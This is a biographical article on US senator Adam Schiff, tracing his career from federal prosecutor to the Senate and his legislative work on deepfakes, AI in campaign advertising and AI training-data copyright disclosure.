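# Adam Schiff: his career from prosecutor to US senator, and his work on deepfakes, copyright and AI

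## Prosecutor, state senator and congressman, 1982 to 2014

Adam Schiff (born 1960) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician and, as of December 2026, the junior United States senator from California. He took the oath on December 9, 2024, and his term runs until January 2031, according to the official biography in Voteview's *SCHIFF, Adam (1960-)*. Before that he spent almost 24 years in the House of Representatives, four in the California State Senate and about six as a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles. He turned to artificial intelligence late in his career, focusing first on its use to fake video of politicians and then on copyright. By 2026 he wanted the federal government to license the most capable AI models.

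Schiff earned a political science degree from Stanford in 1982 and a law degree from Harvard in 1985. He then spent a year as a law clerk, or legal assistant, to Judge William Matthew Byrne Jr. of the federal district court in Los Angeles. Legilist's *Adam B. Schiff* also lists a period in private practice, without dates. From 1987 to 1993 he prosecuted federal crimes in Los Angeles as an assistant US attorney. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Adam Schiff Bio* (2025) credits him with starting the first environmental crimes unit in the US attorney's office there. Much of his work was on white-collar crime, such as fraud and political corruption, but he made his name with a spying case.

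### The Miller case

Richard Miller was a 20-year FBI veteran on the Los Angeles squad that worked against Soviet intelligence. In October 1984 the FBI arrested him with Svetlana Ogorodnikova, a Soviet émigré with whom he was having an affair, and her husband. Prosecutors charged that Miller had passed her a classified manual for a promised $65,000 in gold and cash. Miller said he had been trying to infiltrate the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, without telling his superiors. He was the first FBI agent charged with espionage, and the government needed three trials to get a conviction that held.

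The jury at the 1985 trial deadlocked, and two jurors said afterwards that they believed Miller's story. US attorney Robert Bonner retried the case himself in 1986 and won after four months, and the judge sentenced Miller to two life terms plus 50 years. In April 1989 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction 3-0 because the jury had heard the results of Miller's lie-detector tests. Deseret News reported that the court reasoned that the tests had made Miller's later admissions more believable, and that the prosecution's case rested on those admissions.

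Schiff prosecuted only the third trial, in 1990, having joined the office the year after Bonner won Miller's conviction. Bonner, who had hired Schiff and assigned him the case, told Rowley in *Schiff Honed Impeachment Skills at Trial of FBI Agent Turned Spy* that he chose him because "he tried cases, he got good results". This time Miller gave up his right to a jury, hoping for a quick end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former FBI Agent Miller Waives Jury Trial in Spy Case*, so Judge Robert Takasugi decided the case alone. Schiff opened in August by telling Takasugi that Miller had betrayed his country out of lust and "to make a quick buck", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Miller’s Third Spy Trial Opens*.

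Takasugi found Miller guilty that October but accepted part of the defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Miller Found Guilty 2nd Time* reported his conclusion that Miller had once meant to become a double agent to improve his standing at the FBI, but had given in to Ogorodnikova's demands for secrets after she enticed him with money and sex. In February 1991 Takasugi sentenced Miller to 20 years. Schiff had asked for the maximum, the same life terms plus 50 years as before, and complained that the lighter sentence sent would-be spies "a far more ambiguous message", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Miller Gets 20-Year Term for Spying* (1991). An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1993. Miller left prison in May 1994, after a judge shortened his sentence.

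The strength of the evidence is a little unclear. Bonner called it circumstantial because, he said, Miller never confessed. That is hard to reconcile with the appeals. The 1989 ruling depended on Miller's admissions, and in the 1993 opinion Circuit Judge Beezer recorded Miller's complaint that the FBI had used his Mormon faith to coerce a confession.

Schiff has often referred back to the case. While investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, he told the Jewish Journal (2017) that working again on a matter involving both the FBI and Russia felt like coming "full circle".

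### State politics

Schiff lost his first three elections. In 1991 he was one of fifteen candidates in a special election for the State Assembly, the lower house of California's legislature, and boasted of having won 70 cases without a loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trouble-Plagued Area Has No Lack of Candidates*. In 1994 he lost twice to James Rogan, a Republican and former judge, in a different district around Glendale. Rogan won a special election in May by 52.9% to 25.7%, according to JoinCalifornia's *May 3, 1994 Special Election* (1994).

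The November rematch was closer. Rogan received 47,895 votes to 38,319 for Schiff, who ran as a moderate Democrat with a law enforcement background. Schiff called his Republican opponent a captive of the Christian fundamentalists who had given Rogan's campaign more than $55,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *43RD ASSEMBLY DISTRICT* (1994), Rogan replied that Schiff was a liberal afraid of having his secular views challenged.

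Two years later Schiff won a State Senate seat covering Burbank, Glendale and Pasadena, beating the Republican assemblywoman Paula Boland. At 36 he was the chamber's youngest member. During his four-year term he chaired the Judiciary Committee, the Public Employment and Retirement Committee, the Joint Committee on the Arts and a select committee on juvenile justice.

Schiff's most visible law as a state senator, enacted in 1998, transferred a stalled light rail project from the county transit agency to a new construction authority. The line, which runs from Los Angeles to Pasadena, opened in July 2003 as the Gold Line. Supporters began calling Schiff its father, and his offices have repeated the title.

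Schiff campaigned for the state senate in 1996 on his support for the death penalty and for California's "three strikes" law, which set a sentence of 25 years to life for a third felony. The Los Angeles Times (2024) found that nearly 40% of the 142 bills he introduced in four years concerned policing, criminal procedure or public safety. Several of the harshest failed, including one that would have let prosecutors try children as young as 14 as adults for murder and rape, and one that would have sent children who committed serious offenses at school to juvenile detention or military-style boot camps. A bill to make it a felony to hire an undocumented immigrant also failed.

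Some of Schiff's stronger bills also became law. They clarified and expanded the state's three-strikes policy and lifted a five-year cap on extra prison time for nonviolent crimes. The state also enacted the Schiff-Cárdenas Juvenile Justice Crime Prevention Act of 2000, which set aside $121.3 million a year for local policing and the same amount for programs to keep young people out of crime. Later studies found that children in those programs were less likely to be arrested or jailed.

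Jody Armour, a law professor at the University of Southern California, puts Schiff "at the vanguard" of the punitive politics of the 1990s. Bob Hertzberg, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's Public Safety Committee at the time, remembers him as "middle of the road" in a party that was responding to voters' fear of crime. The failed bills are some evidence for Armour's view, since they were too punitive to pass in California even in the years of three strikes. The 2000 act supports Hertzberg's. Tony Cárdenas, its co-author, has said he wanted a former prosecutor's name on the bill to deflect accusations of being soft on crime. Schiff said in 2024 that he would not strike the same balance again and that he no longer supports the death penalty.

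### The 2000 election

By 2000 Rogan was a congressman with a national following. He had been one of the House members who prosecuted President Bill Clinton in the Senate impeachment trial of 1999, and the race for his seat became a proxy for the fight over impeachment. The seat was also becoming harder for him to hold. Democrats now had a seven-point lead in voter registration in the district, and Rogan had won by only three points in 1998, against a little-known opponent.

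Schiff seldom mentioned impeachment in his 2000 campaign against Rogan. The Los Angeles Times' *Schiff Claims Victory; Rogan Doesn’t Concede* (2000) reported that both candidates focused on narrow groups of local voters, especially about 23,000 Armenian Americans. Schiff had won state money for a documentary on the mass killing of Armenians between 1915 and 1923, and Rogan pushed a House resolution to call it genocide. Together, the campaigns ran more than 140 advertisements a day on Armenian cable television alone.

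Schiff won by 113,708 votes to 94,518, or 52.7% to 43.8% (Akashic, *Elections / 2000 · House · CA-27*). The candidates spent $11.5 million, and parties and interest groups added an estimated $7.5 million (Simon, 2012, *Berman-Sherman House race sets spending record*). The previous record for a House race, set in 1996, was $8.9 million. It is doubtful that the money changed anything. Just before the vote, a spokesman for the Republicans' House campaign committee said that without the money "the result might be the same".

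The experience pushed Schiff toward his first cause in Washington, campaign finance reform. He and a Republican colleague organized new members behind the McCain-Feingold bill, which banned unregulated donations to political parties. President George W. Bush signed it in March 2002.

### How Congress handles bills

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber then refers it to the committee that covers its subject, and most bills never get further, so introducing a bill is weak evidence that it will become law. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber may vote on it, though in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate first. The other chamber has to pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto.

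One of Schiff's own bills, the Daniel Pearl Freedom of the Press Act, became law. He introduced it in October 2009 with Mike Pence, then a Republican congressman, and Senator Christopher Dodd. Named after an American journalist whom terrorists had murdered in Pakistan, it required the State Department to examine attacks on the press more closely in its annual human rights reports. The House passed it by 403 votes to 12. The Senate agreed unanimously, but only after removing a program of grants to promote press freedom, and President Barack Obama signed the shorter version in May 2010.

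A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. A sponsor who wants to try again has to start over with a new bill. Schiff's effort to have the House recognize the Armenian genocide, for example, spanned several Congresses. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved his resolution in 2007, but it lost support after Turkey objected. The committee approved it again in 2010, by a single vote, and the full House adopted it in October 2019, by 405 to 11. A resolution of this kind expresses the view of one chamber and doesn't need the president's signature. The Congress sitting in December 2026 ends in early January 2027, and its pending bills will lapse then.

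A committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and on an investigative committee can usually compel witnesses to appear. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority, leads that party's questioning but cannot set the agenda. Schiff directed 11 staff as ranking member of the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US intelligence agencies and does much of its work in secret, and expected to have 25 as chair, according to a magazine profile that the radio station 600 WREC (2018) reposted.

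### The first years in the House

In October 2002 Schiff voted to authorize the invasion of Iraq. When asked in February 2015 whether he regretted the vote, he replied "Absolutely". He said that the intelligence on Saddam Hussein had been "dead wrong" and that the vote had set off a chain of events with disastrous consequences. He continued to support military spending and voted for every increase in the defense budget.

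Schiff drew on his experience as a prosecutor when the House impeached two federal judges. In an impeachment, the House brings the charges and the Senate holds the trial, where a few House members, called managers, act as prosecutors. The Biographical Directory of the U.S. Congress lists Schiff as a manager in the cases of Samuel Kent of Texas and, in 2010, G. Thomas Porteous Jr. of Louisiana. Kent resigned before the Senate could try him. The Senate convicted Porteous and removed him from office. Schiff, who had taken his seat from one of Clinton's impeachment managers, had been a manager twice before the first impeachment of Donald Trump.

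Schiff did some work on copyright in his early years in Congress, but not much. He sat on the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee for the courts, the internet and intellectual property. In October 2003 he and the Republican congressman Bob Goodlatte founded the Congressional International Anti-Piracy Caucus with two senators, Gordon Smith and Joseph Biden. *Congressman Adam B. Schiff*, a biography published by his office in about 2006, says the caucus was meant to stem "the growing problem of intellectual property theft". A caucus is an informal group that cannot write or block laws. The biography also names about ten bills that Schiff had introduced, on subjects from DNA databases to nuclear materials, but none on copyright.

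Schiff's constituents had a stake in copyright. Burbank, a center of film and television production, was in his district from the start, and the president of the union for stage and film crews flew in from New York to campaign for him in 2000. SNAC's *Schiff, Adam B. (Adam Bennett), 1960-* records that his district took in Hollywood and West Hollywood when California redrew its districts after the 2010 census. Schiff had also written screenplays, including a post-Holocaust story and a murder mystery, but Michigan Public (2019) reports that none sold. His bills on AI and copyright, two decades after the caucus, concerned some of the same constituents.

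He was more active as a legislator on surveillance. After the press revealed that the Bush administration had been wiretapping without warrants, Schiff and the Republican Jeff Flake got an amendment adopted in 2007. It stated that the government could lawfully collect foreign intelligence inside the United States only under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires approval from a special court. Schiff joined the Intelligence Committee in 2008.

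In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Schiff criticized the program and in 2014 introduced the Telephone Metadata Reform Act to prohibit it. He also introduced a bill to have an outside lawyer argue for privacy and civil liberties in certain cases where the surveillance court would otherwise hear only from the government. The phone records bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2015, the month Schiff became the Intelligence Committee's ranking member. Congress stopped the bulk collection later that year with the USA FREEDOM Act.

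## The Intelligence Committee and the first warnings about deepfakes, 2015 to 2023

Schiff had been ranking member for about eighteen months when Russian military hackers began releasing material stolen from the Democratic Party. In September 2016 he and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced that Russian intelligence agencies were trying to influence the election. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia two weeks later.

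Schiff's greatest fear that year was that Russia would slip forged documents in among the real ones, where victims would find them almost impossible to rebut, according to the transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Even if a victim eventually exposed the forgery, he said, "the damage would be done".

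The committee's inquiry into the 2016 election uncovered that staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, had posed online as American activists, including supporters of Black Lives Matter. The committee questioned Google, Facebook and Twitter about this in November 2017 and June 2020. At the second hearing, *Emerging Trends in Online Foreign Influence Operations*, Schiff (2020) called the Russian operation "breathtaking and audacious".

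Schiff sometimes suspected Russia on weak evidence. In January 2018, he and Dianne Feinstein pressed Twitter and Facebook to say how many Russian-linked accounts had joined #ReleaseTheMemo, an online campaign to publish a Republican memo about the FBI (Feinstein and Schiff, 2018). Twitter staff who checked the earliest posts found no sign of Russian accounts, according to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in 2023.

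### The dispute over the Russia inquiry

The memo was part of a long quarrel between Schiff and the committee's Republicans over whether Donald Trump's campaign had worked with Russia and whether the FBI had investigated it honestly.

In March 2017 Schiff told the interviewer Chuck Todd that there was "more than circumstantial evidence now" that the Trump campaign had colluded with Russia, but eleven days later he told CNN that it was too early to say anything definitive.

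Robert Mueller, the special counsel who took over the federal investigation that May, submitted his report to the attorney general in March 2019, and the Justice Department published a redacted version in April. He concluded that Russia had interfered systematically and that the Trump campaign had expected to benefit from the stolen material. He did not establish that anyone in the campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government. He neither accused Trump of obstructing justice nor exonerated him.

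In March 2019, after the attorney general summarized Mueller's conclusions, all nine Republicans on the committee called on Schiff to resign as its chair. He answered with a list of the Trump campaign's contacts with Russians, which he called immoral and corrupt. He had also argued that evidence of collusion could be "clear and convincing" without amounting to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

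That distinction is fair. The Republican-controlled Senate Intelligence Committee gave it some support in 2020, when it described Trump campaign chairman Paul Manafort's dealings with a Russian intelligence officer as a grave counterintelligence threat. But Schiff's claim in March 2017 went further than the public evidence at the time. James Clapper, Obama's director of national intelligence, told the House committee later that year that he had seen no direct evidence of a conspiracy.

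Schiff fared worse on the FBI's conduct. In February 2018 Devin Nunes, then the committee's Republican chair, released the memo, accusing the FBI of relying on a dossier by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, to get court permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Nunes complained that the FBI had not told the court that the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign had paid for Steele's work. In a rival memo released later that month, Schiff argued that the FBI had made only narrow use of Steele's material and had not left out anything important.

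Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, contradicted Schiff on both points in December 2019. He found that Steele's material had been "central and essential" to the decision to seek the wiretap, and he counted 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications. Horowitz also found that the FBI had enough reason to open its Russia investigation, and he found no evidence that political bias had driven that decision. Nunes's memo has therefore held up better than Schiff's on the Page wiretap, but it doesn't support the wider claim that the whole investigation was a political plot. Schiff told Fox News that Horowitz had found serious abuses he hadn't known about, and asked people to judge him on what he knew in 2018.

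### Impeachment, removal and censure

In 2019 Schiff led much of the House inquiry into whether Trump had withheld military aid to make Ukraine announce an investigation of Joe Biden. Early in the inquiry, Schiff damaged his credibility by saying that the committee had not spoken directly with the whistleblower whose complaint started it. The whistleblower had approached a committee aide before filing the complaint, and Schiff later conceded that he should have been clearer. On December 18 the House impeached Trump for abuse of power, by 230 votes to 197, and for obstruction of Congress, by 229 to 198. Schiff then led the seven managers at the Senate trial. In February 2020 the Senate acquitted Trump of abuse of power by 52 to 48, with Mitt Romney the only Republican voting to convict, and of obstruction by 53 to 47.

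In July 2021, Speaker Nancy Pelosi appointed Schiff to the select committee on the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He led its June 2022 hearing on Trump's pressure on state election officials.

Republicans won back the House that November. In January 2023 the new speaker, Kevin McCarthy, refused to reappoint Schiff to the Intelligence Committee. McCarthy could do this without a House vote because the speaker chooses that committee's members. He accused Schiff of misusing the committee, and Schiff called his removal "political payback" for investigating Trump.

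The House censured Schiff on June 21, 2023, by 213 votes to 209, with six Republicans voting "present". Censure is a formal reprimand that takes away no powers. In the resolution, Republicans accused Schiff of misleading the public about the 2016 election and during the impeachment inquiry through "falsehoods, misrepresentations and abuses of sensitive information". A week earlier, 20 Republicans had helped block a version that also proposed a $16 million fine. Schiff denied the accusations, called them defamatory and said he would wear the vote as a badge of honor.

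### How deepfakes work

By the time of the censure, Schiff had been warning about deepfakes for almost five years. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The name combines "fake" with "deep learning", a method by which software learns patterns from many examples. The word comes from a Reddit user who published software for making fake pornography, according to VOA's *House Intelligence Chief Presses Social Media Companies on Deepfake Policies*. Few people knew it before late 2017, when Reddit groups that shared the software began to grow, VentureBeat (2018) reported. Most early videos put famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers.

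Early face-swapping software learned from many pictures of two people. Its encoder reduced any face to a compact description of its expression, angle and lighting. Its two decoders each learned to rebuild one person's face from such a description. To make a fake, the user ran video of the first person through the encoder and then through the second person's decoder. The result was the second person's face with the first person's expressions, frame by frame.

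A different technique, the generative adversarial network, trains two programs against each other. One produces images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and both improve during training. Detection is hard partly because a forger can use a detector to train a better forgery program.

### The 2018 letter

On September 13, 2018, Schiff and two House members from Florida, Democrat Stephanie Murphy and Republican Carlos Curbelo, wrote to Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence. They asked for an unclassified report on how foreign governments could use deepfakes against the United States, any cases so far, possible countermeasures and which agencies should take the lead. "Deepfakes could become a potent tool for hostile powers", Schiff warned in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers ask intelligence community for 'deepfakes' assessment* (2018). The deadline was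 December 14, after the midterm elections. An aide to Schiff said the request "wasn't pegged to the election" and that a substantial review would take time.

Murphy had drafted an amendment that July that would have required a very similar report (House Rules Committee, 2018). Several senators had also raised the subject that year.

Vice's *Lawmakers Demand Intelligence Community Release a Report on Deepfakes* agreed that the subject deserved Congress's attention but suggested that the lawmakers might have the wrong victims in mind. It argued that consent and people's control over their own bodies were more serious questions. This was a strong objection, given what most deepfakes showed at the time. The letter mentioned blackmail but treated misinformation as the greater concern.

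The intelligence agencies soon took a similar view to Schiff's. In their annual threat assessment in January 2019, they predicted that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns, according to an article on the website of Rep. Crawford, a Republican member of the committee.

### The June 2019 hearing

As chair, Schiff held a hearing on deepfakes on June 13, 2019. Three weeks earlier, a video of Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words, had drawn millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. Schiff noted that this was a "cheapfake", edited by hand without AI. He then played examples of deepfakes, including a cloned voice that a journalist had used to fool his own mother. He also showed four portraits and asked which of the people were real, though none were.

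Schiff asked his colleagues to imagine three cases in the 2020 election:

- A foreign state releases a video of a candidate accepting a bribe.
- A hacker publishes "stolen" audio of two world leaders in a conversation that never took place.
- A troll farm, a group paid to post under false identities, uses AI to write fake news stories faster than journalists can check them.

Later in the hearing he added that Russia might use fake videos of police violence against people of color to inflame racial divisions. He also pointed out that an alibi would often be useless. For example, a politician could not disprove a fake phone recording by showing that they were elsewhere, because the call could have taken place at any time.

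Schiff also worried that once people knew deepfakes existed, a politician caught on a real recording could dismiss it as fake. Danielle Citron, a law professor and one of the four witnesses, had named this the "liar's dividend" with her colleague Bobby Chesney. She told the committee that Trump had already benefited from it by denying that a recording of himself was real.

The witnesses agreed that no single measure would be enough. Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI company OpenAI, called AI "an accelerant" of an old problem. He wanted platforms to share detection tools, as they already shared information about cyberattacks, and he wanted more money for detection research. He urged the government to measure the technology's progress, which it could do from published papers and code. He also said that AI developers should think harder about how they released their work and that the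 public needed better education about AI.

David Doermann, a computer scientist who had started the Pentagon's research program on detecting altered media, said he could judge a single video with high confidence in 15 or 20 minutes, but the difficulty was doing this for everything people posted. He recommended that platforms check material before it spread, delay it if necessary, and attach warnings to fakes they did not remove. He also wanted journalists and ordinary users to have the same detection tools. He did not expect to defeat forgers permanently, since they far outnumbered the people trying to catch them. He said a high school student with a gaming computer could train deepfake software overnight.

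Clint Watts, a researcher on influence operations, proposed a law barring US officials and agencies from using fake material. He also recommended digital signatures to show when and where someone had recorded a video, common labeling standards, public education, and intelligence work on who was acquiring the technology. He said the State and Defense Departments should prepare for deepfakes meant to provoke violence against Americans abroad. When Schiff asked how to respond to a Russian deepfake of Biden, Watts suggested a rapid rebuttal, cyber operations and sanctions on the people responsible. But he thought the greatest threat might come from companies, political groups and wealthy activists within the United States.

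Citron concentrated on individual victims. In April 2018 someone had put the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, into a pornographic video. The video spread to phones across India, along with her home address. Ayyub stopped working and stayed offline for months. Citron was helping to write a narrow model law against harmful impersonation, though she warned that prosecutors would often be unable to find the culprit or bring a foreigner to court. She also advised candidates to promise not to use deepfakes and to arrange contacts at the platforms in advance.

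### Whether platforms should be liable

Because of these limits on prosecution, Schiff asked Citron whether it was time to end platforms' immunity for what their users post and require them to meet "a certain standard of care". Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from lawsuits over such posts.

Citron proposed keeping the immunity but limiting it to services with reasonable practices for moderating content. A court would look at a platform's general approach rather than its decision about a single post. Nunes objected that everything would then depend on the meaning of "reasonable". Citron replied that courts already decide such questions in negligence cases.

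The strongest disagreement was over whether platforms should remove videos. Citron thought they should have taken down the Pelosi clip. Jim Himes, a Democrat, called that one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, because he thought it threatened the tradition of satirizing politicians. Watts also opposed a general rule that platforms remove such material, citing a doctored picture in the satirical paper *The Onion* that showed Biden with a Camaro at the White House. Nunes said that platforms already banned conservatives more often than Democrats and that any filter would reflect its maker's bias.

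Citron would have exempted satire and parody, which answered Himes's objection. Clark made the more practical objection that people would set up new platforms to escape the rules. Doermann also thought it was too late to hold social media to a publisher's editorial duties, though Citron said she was not asking for that. Schiff did not commit to any change in the law.

### The letters to the platforms

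On July 15, 2019, Schiff wrote to the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google. He told them that 2016 "may have just been the prologue" and asked about their policies on deepfakes, their research on detecting them, and how they had handled the Pelosi video.

The companies replied on July 31 that they were considering new policies. YouTube, which Google owns, had removed the Pelosi video. Facebook had left it up with a warning and limited its spread, and Twitter had found that it broke no rules. Kern's *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos* reports that Twitter also promised to remove deepfakes that violated its election rules. Schiff said the companies had begun to think seriously about the problem but were "far from ready".

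Twitter's figures, reported in The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video* (2019), suggest that AI was a small part of that problem. The slowed-down clip had 797 views on Twitter. Another video that Trump had shared, made by selectively editing real footage of Pelosi, had about 6.37 million. In January 2020 Facebook banned misleading videos made with AI, but the ban would not have covered either video.

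### What became law

Congress enacted its first deepfake provisions in the annual defense act that Trump signed on December 20, 2019. None of them restricted making or sharing deepfakes. The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* gave the director of national intelligence 180 days to send the congressional intelligence committees an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed. The report had to cover the abilities of China and Russia in particular, possible countermeasures, and which offices should take the lead. Schiff, Murphy and Curbelo had requested a similar report in 2018.

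The director must also notify the committees of any credible evidence that a foreign entity has used, or will use, deepfakes or AI-written text against US elections, if the director can attribute the campaign. These notices are not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the rule works. The act also required annual updates to the report, but Congress repealed that requirement in December 2022.

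Another provision authorized up to $5 million in prizes for technology that automatically detects deepfakes, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). Schiff has a good claim to some credit for it, because in June 2019 he introduced the House's intelligence authorization bill, the *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019), which included a deepfake prize. The House passed the bill in July, and Congress later included an intelligence act of the same name in the defense act.

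The next year's defense act, which became law over Trump's veto, required the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes every year for five years, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Laws Address Deepfakes*. The act also ordered a study of online deception aimed at service members and their families, including the use of deepfakes in information warfare, according to AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title V, Section 589F*.

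### The fears of 2019 in hindsight

Voice impersonation has become a problem. In January 2024 a political consultant used an AI copy of Biden's voice in calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The consultant was American, as Watts had predicted. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that an impostor using an AI version of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice had been contacting senior officials. Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had attended the 2019 hearing, asked the State Department for answers about the case (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

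There is much less evidence that a deepfake has decided an American election. US intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not yet transformed them, which is roughly what Clark had told the committee. The public record since then is incomplete. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, chose not to release a declassified version of the agencies' assessment of the 2024 elections, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Padilla (2025).

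The liar's dividend has also appeared in practice. In September 2025 Trump dismissed a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his press office had indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

The federal government has responded most firmly to the harm to private individuals that Citron described. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

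## The Senate campaign and the copyright disclosure bills, 2023 to early 2026

Schiff was already running for retiring Senator Dianne Feinstein's seat when the House censured him in June 2023. Feinstein died that September, and Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Laphonza Butler to hold the seat until the election. Schiff's main Democratic rivals were House colleagues Katie Porter, known for questioning witnesses with a whiteboard, and Barbara Lee, who had cast the only vote in Congress against authorizing the war in Afghanistan. CalMatters (2024) described the three candidates' voting records as largely identical, though only Schiff refused to call for a ceasefire in Gaza.

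California puts every candidate on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the November election, whatever their party. Schiff spent $38 million before the primary, more than all his opponents combined. Many of his advertisements presented the Republican Steve Garvey, a former Los Angeles Dodgers first baseman, as his real opponent and "too conservative for California". This raised Garvey's profile among Republicans, and Porter accused Schiff of trying to keep her off the November ballot to get an easier race. Her own advertisements promoted another Republican, Eric Early, to take votes from Garvey. On March 5, 2024, Schiff won 31.6% of the vote, Garvey 31.5%, Porter 15.3% and Lee 9.8%. The effect of the advertisements is hard to judge because turnout was also low among young people, whose votes Porter depended on.

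Schiff made Trump the focus of the general election too. In the only debate, he called Garvey a "MAGA mini-me in a baseball uniform", according to Axios' *Democratic Rep. Adam Schiff defeats Steve Garvey in California Senate race* (2024). He won by 9,036,252 votes to 6,312,594, or 58.9% to 41.1%. The same day, he also won a separate election for the last weeks of Feinstein's term. Butler resigned on December 8 so that Schiff could start early. Newsom appointed him to the vacancy, and Vice President Kamala Harris swore him in on December 9.

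### AI in campaign advertising

Schiff's work on AI and elections in 2023 and 2024 mostly concerned campaign advertisements. A law from the 1970s bars federal candidates from fraudulently posing as another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. In May 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to clarify that the ban covers deceptive AI advertisements. The commissioners split 3-3 on June 22 over whether to invite public comments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). That month Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video with what appeared to be AI-made images of Trump hugging the government scientist Anthony Fauci.

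In July Schiff led a group of 50 lawmakers who urged the FEC to reconsider. They argued in a letter that acting on the petition was "well within the FEC's authority" (Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, 2023). O'Sullivan reported in *Democratic lawmakers call on FEC to consider crackdown on deepfake campaign ads* that Allen Dickerson, one of the three Republican commissioners, thought Congress had not given the agency that power. In August the commission unanimously agreed to take comments on a second petition. Schiff, Luján and colleagues (2023) wrote again in October, asking the commission to apply the ban to deliberately deceptive AI content and to require disclaimers on advertisements that used AI.

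Schiff's own bills gave some support to Dickerson's view. The *AI Ads Act* (2024) would have added AI to the statute, extended the ban from candidates and their staff to everyone, and removed the condition that the deception be damaging. In September 2024 Schiff joined the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick and two other House members in backing another bill to expand the FEC's powers. Fitzpatrick said the agency lacked the authority to protect the election. According to Newsday, Schiff called the bill "probably the lowest hanging fruit there is" but doubted that it would pass that year. It did not pass, and the FEC decided that September not to write a new rule, though it issued guidance that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

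Schiff reintroduced the AI Ads Act in July 2026 with Representative Ro Khanna. In a newspaper article that summer, he criticized Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, for a deepfake that showed his opponent, Jon Ossoff, saying things Ossoff had never said. Schiff also named two AI videos by California candidates, Steve Hilton and Spencer Pratt, that his bill would not restrict because they are parody, according to his office's *In New Sacramento Bee Op-Ed, Sen. Schiff Calls for New Guardrails*. The same article promoted his PAID Act, which would require online influencers to disclose when a campaign has paid for a post.

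The AI Ads Act covers less than Schiff has warned about. The offense would still be pretending to act for a candidate or political group. The bill would probably not cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, the first case he described at the 2019 deepfake hearing, unless the maker passed the video off as a campaign's work.

### Why creators want disclosure

Schiff's copyright bills deal with a different use of AI. To build a generative AI model, a developer collects a very large amount of text, music, images or video, often by copying it from websites. Training adjusts the model's numerical values until it can produce similar material. The finished model contains those values but no list of the works used in training, and developers seldom publish one.

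A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books therefore has little way to confirm it. She can ask the model for a story in her style, but even if the imitation is good, the model might have learned from reviews and quotations. The novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that when he discovered an AI system could generate storylines like his, it felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had created (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). An author who doesn't know which companies copied her work can't ask them for a license fee, and she will struggle to sue them.

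### The two bills compared

Schiff had helped found an anti-piracy caucus in 2003, but he did not take up copyright in his AI legislation until April 2024, a month after the primary, when he introduced the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* in the House without a cosponsor. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Comments*. On February 10, 2026, he and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a revised version in the Senate, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act.

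Though the bills differ in their details, both would require a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, and a public online database of all notices.

| | 2024 House bill | CLEAR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Anyone who creates or significantly alters a training dataset for a generative AI system | Anyone who uses a training dataset in training or releasing a generative AI model |
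| Works covered | All works under US copyright | Works registered with the Copyright Office, and certain sound recordings from before 1972 |
| Detail | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of any copyrighted works, and the dataset's web address if it is public | The same, for "each" copyrighted work |
| Deadline for new models | 30 days before consumers get access | 30 days before any release or commercial use, including use inside an organization |
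| Deadline for existing models | 30 days after the act takes effect | 30 days after the Register issues regulations |
| Penalty | At least $5,000, with no maximum | At least $5,000 for each failure to file, up to $2.5 million a year |
| Right to sue | None | Copyright owners can seek the penalty, a court order and their legal costs |

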